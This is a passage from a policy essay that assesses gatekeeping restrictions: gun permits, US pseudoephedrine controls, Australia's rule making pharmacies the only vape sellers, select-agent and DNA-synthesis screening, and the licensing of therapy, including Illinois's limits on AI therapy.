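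Encouragingly, the results point in opposite directions, as they should if permits work, but each study follows only one state. Artificial Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state with few murders, so a few bad years there would make Connecticut's law look successful. Missouri widened its self-defence law when it dropped the permit. Researchers also cannot calculate the usual margins of error with much confidence when only one state changes its law.

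Later work tested these estimates. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) compared Missouri with two groups of states, one that had started with higher gun homicide rates than Missouri and one that had started with lower rates. They reasoned that the true effect should lie between the two results if national trends had affected violent and peaceful states differently. They again found an increase, of about one death a year for every 100,000 people. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed both states for longer and estimated a smaller reduction for Connecticut, of about 28 percent, and a larger increase for Missouri, of about 47 percent. The studies therefore agree much more on the direction of the effects than on their size. Daniel Webster, of Johns Hopkins University, was an author of all four studies, so they are not fully independent.

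Permits may also prevent suicides. Crifasi and colleagues (2015) estimated that gun suicides fell by about 15 percent in Connecticut and rose by about 16 percent in Missouri. A background check rarely identifies someone who is suicidal, but a crisis could pass in the time it takes to visit a police station and wait for a permit.

Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* finds "strong evidence" that licensing reduces gun homicides and suicides. The research organisation RAND has been more cautious. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence of a reduction in suicides, and The Trace (2024) reported that a later edition found limited evidence of fewer mass shootings. The final edition, released in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies of gun policies, up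 from 67 in the first, and reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides. RAND's caution seems right, given how few states have changed their laws.

Nobody has established which part of a permit requirement accounts for the reductions. McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit, and did not find similar reductions there. This suggests that a permit adds something to the check, perhaps because people who buy guns on behalf of others dislike facing the police. The training, the higher age limit or the delay could also explain the difference. If Oregon's legislature does not replace the course that the court struck down, the state will begin issuing permits in 2028 without a training requirement, and researchers could compare its results with Connecticut's.

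## Cold medicine and vapes kept behind the pharmacy counter

Gun permits seem to save lives even though many buyers can get round them. A gatekeeper controls only one way of getting a product, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on how good the other ways are. American states learned this when they restricted pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that is also the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant. Australia had a similar problem in 2024, when it made pharmacies the only legal sellers of vapes.

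Arguments about such restrictions often confuse lower legal sales, lower total use and less harm. Legal sales can fall while people use as much as before because they buy elsewhere. Total use can fall without much effect on harm if the people who stop were in little danger. Harm can also fall while use stays the same, as roughly happened with methamphetamine.

### A supply that collapsed and came back

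In mid-1995, the federal government cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine's ingredients by acting against suppliers rather than shoppers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reported that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

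The price was back to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but they had nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia still thought this was "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply" of a major illegal drug, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs* (2009) quotes. (The DEA is the Drug Enforcement Administration.)

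A big enough shortage does reduce use and injuries, even among people with an addiction, but it is hard to make one last. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder but not as tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993, then limited large sales of related medicines in 1996 and 2000 but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers switched to whatever remained unregulated, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). Many ended up using ordinary cold medicine from shops.

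### What the logbook achieved

Oklahoma put pseudoephedrine behind the counter in 2004, and more than thirty states soon adopted similar rules. Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006. Sellers must store the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identity and keep a logbook that the buyer signs. Nobody may buy more than 3.6 grams in a day or 9 grams in a month. These rules resemble the register that Mill proposed for poisons, with a cap on quantity added, and they don't require the seller to judge what the buyer intends.

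The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Drug Control* (2013). The report counted "lab incidents", meaning police discoveries of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. These peaked at more than 24,000 in 2004 and fell to about 7,000 in 2007, but rose to over 15,000 by 2010.

Officials gave two main reasons for the rebound. Users had learned to make small batches that needed less medicine and equipment. Producers had also taken up "smurfing", recruiting many people to buy the legal amount each and then pooling the purchases. The recruits included students, elderly people and homeless people. A box that cost $7 or less could fetch $30 to $100.

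By the end of 2012, nineteen states were using electronic systems that could block a sale if the buyer had reached the limit at any participating shop. These systems don't help much when every buyer stays under the limit. In Tennessee, police found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The system blocked one of their purchases. Lab incidents in Kentucky rose from 442 in 2008, when the state began electronic tracking, to 1,758 in 2011.

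Blocking sales also made some investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them, which gave the police a list of suspects and grounds for a search warrant. Once those sales were blocked, smurfers no longer stood out in the records.

Lab incidents began falling before most states had acted, so the law does not account for all of the decline before 2007. Dobkin and colleagues therefore used differences in the month when states introduced their restrictions to estimate that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36 percent and domestic production capacity by about a quarter. They could count only the laboratories that police discovered, but the logbooks probably helped police find a larger share of them, in which case the true reduction was larger.

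They found no fall in use. Workplace and hospital drug tests were positive about as often as before, arrests did not change, and the drug did not become more expensive or less pure. Neither group tested was typical of the population, and the workplace data stopped in April 2006. But a serious shortage should have raised the price, as one did in 1995. The most likely explanation is that small American laboratories supplied only a minority of the market. The DEA estimated their share at 35 percent for 2004, and most of the rest probably came across the Mexican border.

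### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Two states went further and required a prescription. Oregon passed its law in July 2005 (Droppers, 2021, *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*), and it took effect a year later. Mississippi followed in July 2010. A doctor could then, in principle, tell a patient with a blocked nose from someone buying for a meth lab.

Lab incidents in Mississippi fell by 66 percent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. But they also fell by more than half in Arkansas and Louisiana, which had no prescription rule. Part of the drop may reflect fewer reports rather than fewer labs, because in February 2011 the DEA ran out of money to clean up labs, which gave local police less reason to report them. In Oregon, incidents had already fallen by nearly 63 percent before the prescription rule began. From 2005 to 2011, they fell by 76 percent in neighbouring California and by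 94 percent in Washington.

GAO tried to isolate the effect of the prescription rule. After adjusting for police presence, distance from Mexico and other factors, it found that the rate of lab incidents in Oregon fell by over 90 percent once the rule took effect. It acknowledged that two earlier studies had found no such effect. Oregon is also a poor test, because its rule began within months of the federal law and few labs were left to close.

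Mississippi is a better example. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, used the synthetic control method, which was also used to study Connecticut's gun permits. They compared Mississippi with a weighted mixture of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri, Kentucky and a very small share of Alaska. Over about two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic state. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each other state had passed the law instead, none showed as large an effect. The District of Columbia, which made up a quarter of the mixture, is a city and so an odd match for Mississippi, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

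The same study found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. Mississippi had no usable data on consumption, so price was the best available sign of whether the drug had become scarce.

### Less harm without less use

The rules had some success. A methamphetamine laboratory in a house or trailer can explode, burn the people inside and contaminate the building for later residents. Police reported more than 21,000 children affected by such laboratories between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee alone placed 1,625 children from these homes in foster care in five years, at a cost of about $70 million. In Oregon, by contrast, an official told GAO that the state had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007. These children had not chosen the risk, so even Mill would have accepted some restriction to protect them.

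Eddie Hawkins, a sheriff, helped draft Mississippi's rule when he was a narcotics agent. In The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022), he explained that the rule was meant to get rid of methamphetamine laboratories, not to solve the state's methamphetamine problem. He thought use of the drug was "probably higher than it's ever been".

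The restriction that brought this improvement also burdened patients. Mississippians bought about 749,000 packs of pseudoephedrine medicines in 2009 and about 191,000 in 2011, counting both prescriptions and ordinary sales but leaving out Walmart. Some of the packs no longer sold must have been going to laboratories, but others had gone to people who now did without or drove to another state. Electronic tracking systems in neighbouring states recorded more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi identification. Arkansas and Alabama passed laws to stop Mississippians from buying the medicine there without a prescription.

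Sales of phenylephrine, the main substitute on open shelves, fell slightly, though they might have risen if most of the lost buyers had been patients. The fall could mean that few real patients lost access, or that patients didn't think the substitute worked. GAO relied on a 2007 judgment by FDA advisers that phenylephrine was effective. In 2023, another panel of FDA advisers unanimously concluded that the standard oral dose does not relieve a blocked nose, so anyone who switched to it in 2010 had lost effective treatment.

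Consumers complained very little, although nobody had surveyed them. Patients could often get a prescription by telephone, and doctors' associations in both states reported no large increase in work. Some patients had a harder time. One woman in Starkville told The Commercial Dispatch that she had to visit a doctor or an urgent care clinic for each prescription, and that she was lucky to have good insurance.

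### The drug that replaced it

Both states dropped the prescription rule in January 2022. Oregon now requires pharmacists to check identification and use an electronic tracking system. In Mississippi, a state senator explained the change by pointing to the growing amount of methamphetamine smuggled from abroad, as AP's *Mississippi law erases prescription some decongestants* reported. Mississippi still limits purchases to 7.2 grams in thirty days, less than federal law allows, according to the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy's *Sale or distribution of products containing limited quantities of pseudoephedrine or ephedrine* (2025). The provision allowing these sales expires in July 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

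By then most home laboratories had disappeared, whether or not prescriptions were required. The DEA recorded only 890 laboratory incidents in 2019, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*. Mexico had tightened its controls on ingredients from 2007, and large producers there responded by switching to chemicals that were easier to get. Their methamphetamine was cheaper and purer than what home laboratories in Mississippi had made.

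The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that most methamphetamine in the United States now comes from Mexico. Over 98 percent of the samples in its 2023 analysis were made by a process that needs no pseudoephedrine. In 2013, GAO described the drug made this way as about half as potent as the home-made kind, but in 2024 the samples averaged 95 percent purity. A substitute that looks inferior when a restriction begins may improve, and the same could happen with downloadable AI models if companies restrict access to their own models.

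American deaths from the class of stimulants that includes methamphetamine reached 36,251 in 2023, then fell by about a fifth in the year to October 2024. The pharmacy rules did not obviously cause the rise. They removed some of the Mexican producers' competitors, but those producers already dominated the market and would probably have grown anyway. Many other things also affect drug deaths.

The case for a prescription rule was therefore much stronger in 2010, when Mississippi police were closing two or three laboratories a day, than in 2021, the rule's last year. By then the rule had much less to prevent, but patients still had to get a prescription. Hawkins feared that the laboratories would return to a state that no longer had officers trained to deal with them. There is little sign of this nationally, since the DEA still describes a precipitous decline in laboratory seizures.

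### When a gatekeeper does not want the job

Arkansas adopted a rule stricter than a logbook but looser than a prescription requirement. Its 2011 law required pharmacists to decide for themselves whether a customer had a legitimate medical need before selling pseudoephedrine without a prescription. Walmart and some other retailers did not want to make that judgement, so they sold the medicine only by prescription, although the law still allowed sales without one.

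Australia met the same reluctance nationally. From October 2021, Australians needed a prescription for vapes containing nicotine, but convenience stores and tobacconists sold them anyway, often labelled nicotine-free. On 1 July 2024, the federal government made pharmacies the only legal sellers of all vapes. The health minister, Mark Butler, had wanted every buyer to need a prescription, but the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and they would not agree, so the requirement lasted only three months for most adults. From 1 October, adults could buy vapes with up to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre after showing identification and talking to a pharmacist. People under 18 and anyone who wanted a stronger product still needed a prescription, and some states kept the requirement for adults too.

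The Pharmacy Guild of Australia, which represents pharmacy owners, objected as soon as the deal became public. The medicines regulator had not approved any vape to help people quit smoking. Pharmacists would have to advise customers on products that had not passed the tests for ordinary medicines, and they worried about who would be liable for any harm. Several large chains announced that they would not sell vapes without a prescription. The law allowed pharmacies to supply vapes but did not require them to, so smokers who wanted to buy legally could have trouble finding a pharmacy that sold them.

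The policy's defenders argue that vapes had become a children's product, sold near schools in bright packets and sweet flavours. They add that pharmacists are more likely than convenience store staff to check a buyer's age and help a smoker quit. Critics reply that illegal sellers, who neither check ages nor know what is in their products, kept most of the market. They also point out that any supermarket can still sell cigarettes, which are much more dangerous. A European court that required consistency would certainly have questioned why cigarettes were treated more leniently.

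The Generation Vape project, run by Cancer Council NSW and the University of Sydney, reported that vaping among people aged 14 to 17 fell between early 2023 and 2025. This is weak evidence for the pharmacy rule, because the period began more than a year before the rule took effect, and in that time the government also banned imports of disposable vapes and stepped up border seizures. Schools and health campaigns were discouraging vaping too. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need a comparison like the one between American states, but Australia changed its law everywhere at once.

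Total use is also a worse guide to harm for vapes than for methamphetamine, because a fall in vaping increases harm if it comes from former smokers going back to cigarettes. An evaluation of the Australian rule would have to track both smoking and vaping, separately for adults and teenagers, and find out where the remaining vapers bought their vapes.

The reluctant pharmacist has the opposite incentive to the doctor in *United States v. Moore*, who earned more by prescribing more methadone. A pharmacist who makes little from a vape and may be blamed for it has good reason to turn everybody away, including the smokers the law was supposed to help. Australia could pay pharmacists for the consultation and protect them from liability when they follow the rules. Or, as many of the critics want, it could license ordinary shops to sell vapes to adults, inspect them and threaten to revoke their licences.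 Those shops would be willing to sell vapes, but they would also profit from every extra sale.

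## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA limited to approved laboratories and customers

A laboratory must register with the US government before it may keep the germs that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, and everyone who handles them must pass a security check. The users themselves therefore need a credential, whereas someone buying cold medicine only shows identification to a licensed pharmacist. The restriction exists to prevent very large-scale harm to third parties, so defending it doesn't require paternalism. But the gatekeeper has to judge what a skilled scientist intends.

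### How the Select Agent Program works

In 1995, an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of dangerous germs. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress barred certain people from possessing such germs, and in 2002 it required every laboratory that kept them to register.

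The law calls these germs and poisons "select agents and toxins". The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to list each one that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether effective treatments and vaccines exist, and other matters such as the needs of children. The Department of Agriculture lists threats to animals and plants. The ordinary virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, presumably because restricting access to samples would achieve little once the virus was circulating everywhere. Some laboratory-made hybrids of it are listed.

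To register, a laboratory describes its building, the agents it wants, the work it plans and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must usually renew every three years. It also needs approval to add a new project or receive a sample. There were 230 registered laboratories and other organisations at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's report for that year. About a third were universities, and most of the others were government bodies.

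Each person with access also undergoes an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. New applicants send the FBI two sets of fingerprints. The FBI checks for fixed grounds for exclusion, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution and unlawful presence in the country. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year, the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. The most common ground for refusal was unlawful presence, which applied to seven people.

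The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. A laboratory that breaks the rules may have to follow a correction plan, pay a fine or lose its registration, and knowingly keeping a listed agent without registering is a crime. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, but it referred 14 matters to the FBI. In 2008, Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million after failing to report that one worker had caught brucellosis and others had been exposed to Q fever.

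The programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody outside a laboratory ill. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, which include any exposure of a worker, and none caused illness. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how many accidents or attacks would have happened without registration. Approved laboratories have also made serious mistakes. In 2015, the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years because its staff believed they had killed it.

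### How companies screen DNA orders

Scientists who want to study a gene often no longer need a sample of the organism. They can send the gene's sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and posts it to them. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

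Companies that screen DNA orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and look more closely at any match of concern. They also verify the buyer's identity, whether the buyer belongs to a genuine organisation, and whether the DNA has a legitimate use. The health department (HHS) set out baseline standards for the industry in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). According to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the guidance also recommends that customers check anyone to whom they pass a sequence of concern and record the transfer. It recommends that manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, check their customers too.

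Unlike users of select agents, customers who order synthetic DNA do not need a government licence. The company decides whether to fill each order, and it faces a milder version of the temptation in *United States v. Moore* because it loses a sale whenever it refuses. Screening also costs money that a less careful competitor can save.

### From voluntary guidance to compulsory rules

The American government first issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House made buying from companies that screen orders a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences. A new president ordered a replacement policy within 90 days in May 2025, but it took a year and a half.

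The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run a job only if a verified screening service has authorised it.

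A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole university. That gives universities a strong reason to police purchases, though some may become more cautious than safety requires.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that even then the policy will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A later president could also revise the policy. In December 2026, companies therefore still choose whether to screen most American orders. The main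 exception is orders for genetic material that the select agent rules already cover, such as a complete genome capable of producing a listed virus.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for companies that make DNA, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass a single law early in the next Congress.

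The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

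Major American DNA companies support a law that covers the whole market. There was good reason to suspect self-interest when Tennessee's funeral directors and Germany's pharmacists defended rules that kept others out, and Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks here too. But the DNA companies have a better argument than the funeral directors did, because a binding rule would impose the same duty on them as on newcomers and stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. The details of the rule could still favor large companies, which can afford an expensive compliance system more easily than small ones. Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work, has a goal that provides a useful test. By 2030 it wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while genetic material remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, according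 to Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

### What the restrictions cost research

Scientists warned after 2001 that the new laws would drive people out of the field. The people best placed to develop an anthrax vaccine are those who work with anthrax, so a restriction that discouraged them could leave the public less safe.

Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, looked for this damage in published papers. They tracked the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, the number of authors, the arrival of new authors and the links between institutions. For comparison, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover.

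Most of the feared damage to research did not occur. After 2002, the numbers of papers and authors grew, collaboration increased, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. American scientists worked more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but less on the kinds of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Authors also began leaving the field faster, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The most striking change was that each million dollars of research funding produced only a fifth to a half as many papers as before.

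The laws may explain only part of this apparently large sacrifice for security. The government greatly increased spending on biological defence after the anthrax letters. Some of the money went to projects that would take years to produce a paper, and scientists drawn to a field by new money may be less productive than those already there. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so comparing the fields cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The boom may also have hidden losses, since the field might have grown even faster without the restrictions. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the quality of the work.

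The government has tried to limit how much these rules hinder research. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged that the way agencies oversaw registered laboratories "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". The order created a top tier for the agents most open to deliberate misuse, so that the strictest precautions would apply only to them, and required officials to consider shortening the list of regulated agents. In January 2025, the government removed three species of *Brucella*, which mainly infect livestock, from the list. Researchers had long complained that the restrictions held back work on animal vaccines.

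The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean their projects had ended or the paperwork was no longer worth doing. Two applications from 2019 were still pending at the start of 2024. One succeeded that year, and the other applicant gave up. Such long delays may partly reflect the time it takes to build a secure laboratory. A survey of scientists who considered this work but chose something else would be more informative than another count of those who stayed.

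### The trusted insider

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. Some of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

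If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was the kind of person a licensing system is designed to approve. He had the right training, a legitimate purpose and a government employer. The FBI's records check for select agents did not exist in 2001, and it would probably not have stopped the attack anyway, because Ivins had no criminal conviction. He kept working with dangerous germs at the institute for several years after the check began.

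A records check can establish someone's identity and parts of their history, but not what they will do next year. Expertise makes this worse, since the training that qualifies someone to work with anthrax also makes them more capable of misusing it. Chan and colleagues describe insiders as a distinct risk because they are already past the verification and monitoring that stop others. Screening DNA customers has the same limit, since a company can confirm that an order comes from a real university without knowing what the scientist there wants it for.

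Defenders of the checks can fairly reply that no safeguard has to stop everyone. Limiting access to about 9,000 identified people excludes nearly everybody who might want to cause an epidemic, including people who never apply because they know they would fail. It also makes investigation far easier. Agents in the anthrax case could check laboratory records and ask why Ivins had spent so many late evenings in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. But such records, like Mill's poison register, deter only people who fear getting caught.

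Better checks could reduce the risk further. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts that had reviewed Ivins's medical records for a federal court concluded that they contained enough to have barred him from such work, had anyone examined them properly. Since 2012, laboratories with top-tier agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to monitor them for signs of trouble afterwards. This is closer to what a good prescriber does than to a gun dealer's background check. But it also lets supervisors act on prejudice, and might make a scientist with depression afraid to see a doctor.

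Nobody knows how much these controls reduce the chance of an attack. Researchers could compare murders in Connecticut with murders in other states because there were enough murders to count. Biological attacks are so rare that decades without one would be weak evidence that a particular check works. The case for the checks therefore rests on how much harm one attack could do and how little a records check costs, which seems sufficient for the deadliest agents. The case is weaker for agents that are hard to turn into weapons, or for a rule that adds years of delay.

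### Why few people have challenged the rules in court

A laboratory that contested its exclusion would have a weak constitutional case. No court has recognised a fundamental right to possess anthrax, so judges would apply rational-basis review. The government could meet that test with its actual reason for the rule, whereas the Supreme Court supplied possible reasons itself when it upheld Oklahoma's restrictions on opticians. Even under a stricter test, preventing an epidemic would be a compelling interest, and the only serious argument would be about whether a particular rule went further than necessary.

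The background checks for guns and for dangerous pathogens both exclude unlawful drug users. The marijuana user who won a gun case in the Supreme Court in June 2026 could rely on the Second Amendment, but a marijuana user refused access to plague bacteria has no such right.

The Select Agent Program controls physical samples, so it raises fewer free speech concerns than rules on what scientists publish would. A law that forbade scientists to publish results without official approval would be a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. In 2011, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, a federal advisory board asked them to leave some details out of their papers, but it had no power to compel them. The board accepted revised versions of both papers the following year.

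The few hundred organisations affected by the rules also have practical reasons not to sue. Most are public bodies or depend on federal grants, so suing the government that funds them would be a poor use of their money. They already have access, so they mostly want faster approvals rather than an end to the system. The new DNA policy gives them even fewer grounds to sue, because the government has wide freedom to attach conditions to its own funding.

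In 2018, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed the case against a man accused of possessing unregistered ricin, a toxin, because the criminal statute referred to an outdated list of regulations that no longer included ricin. The dismissal was not on constitutional grounds, and Congress corrected the reference the next year.

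## Therapy and medical software reserved to licensed clinicians

States have long reserved some kinds of advice to licensed clinicians, and several now forbid companies to offer therapy through AI. Because therapy consists almost entirely of words, as does much of what medical software produces, these rules can face free speech challenges. They also assume that a clinician makes the advice safer, which researchers can test.

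### A counsellor's words in Colorado

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law forbids licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors, meaning any treatment that tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The ban covers conversation as well as physical methods such as electric shocks. Counsellors may still offer acceptance and support to minors exploring their identity, and may help someone undergoing gender transition. Counsellors who break the law can face a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. More than two dozen states have full or partial bans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

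Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to conversations with clients who wanted to change, and did not object to its ban on physical methods. Two lower courts refused to block the law. They classified therapy as professional conduct that happens to involve speech, so they applied rational-basis review.

The Supreme Court had already made that argument difficult in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state would pay for some abortions. California argued that professionals' speech deserved less protection than other people's. The Court disagreed, but it recognised that states have more freedom when they require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, or regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. It also left open the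 possibility that a state could prove a long tradition of regulating some other kind of professional speech.

Colorado relied on the conduct exception and on tradition, and lost *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment". A law that usually regulates conduct can still regulate speech in a particular case. For that reason, the Court had earlier applied strict scrutiny to the ban on supporting terrorist organisations when the government threatened to use it against people who gave those groups legal advice.

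Gorsuch then narrowed the conduct exception to two situations. In the first, a law restricts speech bound up with a separate unlawful act, such as offering contraband for sale. In the second, a law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither. The clients' goals were lawful, and the state admitted that an unlicensed life coach could give the same advice.

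The law also permitted one view of a client's sexuality and punished the opposite view. The majority considered this worse than restricting a whole subject and said governments must nearly always abstain from it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the stricter test. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

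### What the concurrence and the dissent would change

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed that the law discriminated based on viewpoint, and added that a law forbidding counsellors to affirm a minor's sexual orientation would be just as suspect. But Kagan thought a law restricting the subject of a clinician's speech without taking sides would raise a "different and more difficult question". Strict scrutiny might be unnecessary for such a law if it posed little risk of censorship.

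Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misread *NIFLA*. The notice California required in that case applied to every client of a pregnancy centre, whether or not the client received treatment. Colorado regulated what a clinician did while treating a patient, and in talk therapy the treatment consists of words. Jackson argued that every standard of care favours some advice over other advice. In her view, a state can surely punish a dietician who tells an anorexic patient to eat less while permitting the opposite advice. She feared that clinicians could now claim a constitutional right to give cruel or incompetent advice.

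The majority replied that the American Psychiatric Association had classed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. If courts had deferred to professional consensus, a state at that time could have punished counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

Both arguments are strong because they concern different dangers. Jackson is worried about bad therapists, while the majority is worried that the professional consensus may be wrong. But the majority never really explains what a licensing board may do about the dietician before a patient is harmed.

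### What remains of licensing and malpractice law

The majority distinguished Colorado's law from three other kinds. Licensing laws, it said, traditionally concern a person's qualifications, which a state may check without dictating the person's views. Informed-consent laws can compel a surgeon to explain the risks of an operation because the speech accompanies a physical act that would be an assault without consent. Malpractice law leaves some room for unorthodox advice because a patient must prove that a breach of the standard of care caused an injury.

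States therefore have the clearest power to decide who may practise and to respond after someone has been harmed. They have less power to forbid particular advice in advance, which fits Mill's distrust of preventive powers. But it can be hard to prove in court that therapy caused harm, since a depressed client may get worse for many reasons.

In the ruling, the majority noted that the first state law licensing counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, and did not consider that a long enough tradition to excuse Colorado's ban. A company that wanted to offer therapy without a licence could argue that the tradition is also too short to justify requiring one. The majority did not decide whether a state may reserve talk therapy to licensed people.

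Commentators disagree about how far the decision will reach. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts a spate of challenges to limits on what professionals tell their clients. Another of its opinion articles, *Doctors Can't Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* (2026), welcomes the ruling, arguing that patients also benefit when clinicians can speak their minds.

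### What Illinois reserves to licensed therapists

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, enacted in August 2025, forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This applies whatever views the provider expresses. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

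Licensed therapists may use AI for two kinds of work, as long as they take full responsibility for it:

- Administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages that contain no therapeutic advice.
- Supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding outside services. If the therapist records or transcribes the session for this purpose, the client must first receive a written explanation and consent specifically. Accepting general terms of use does not count.

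Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

The act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, presumably so that the limits on AI do not apply to psychiatrists, but read literally, the act then forbids physicians to offer therapy at all.

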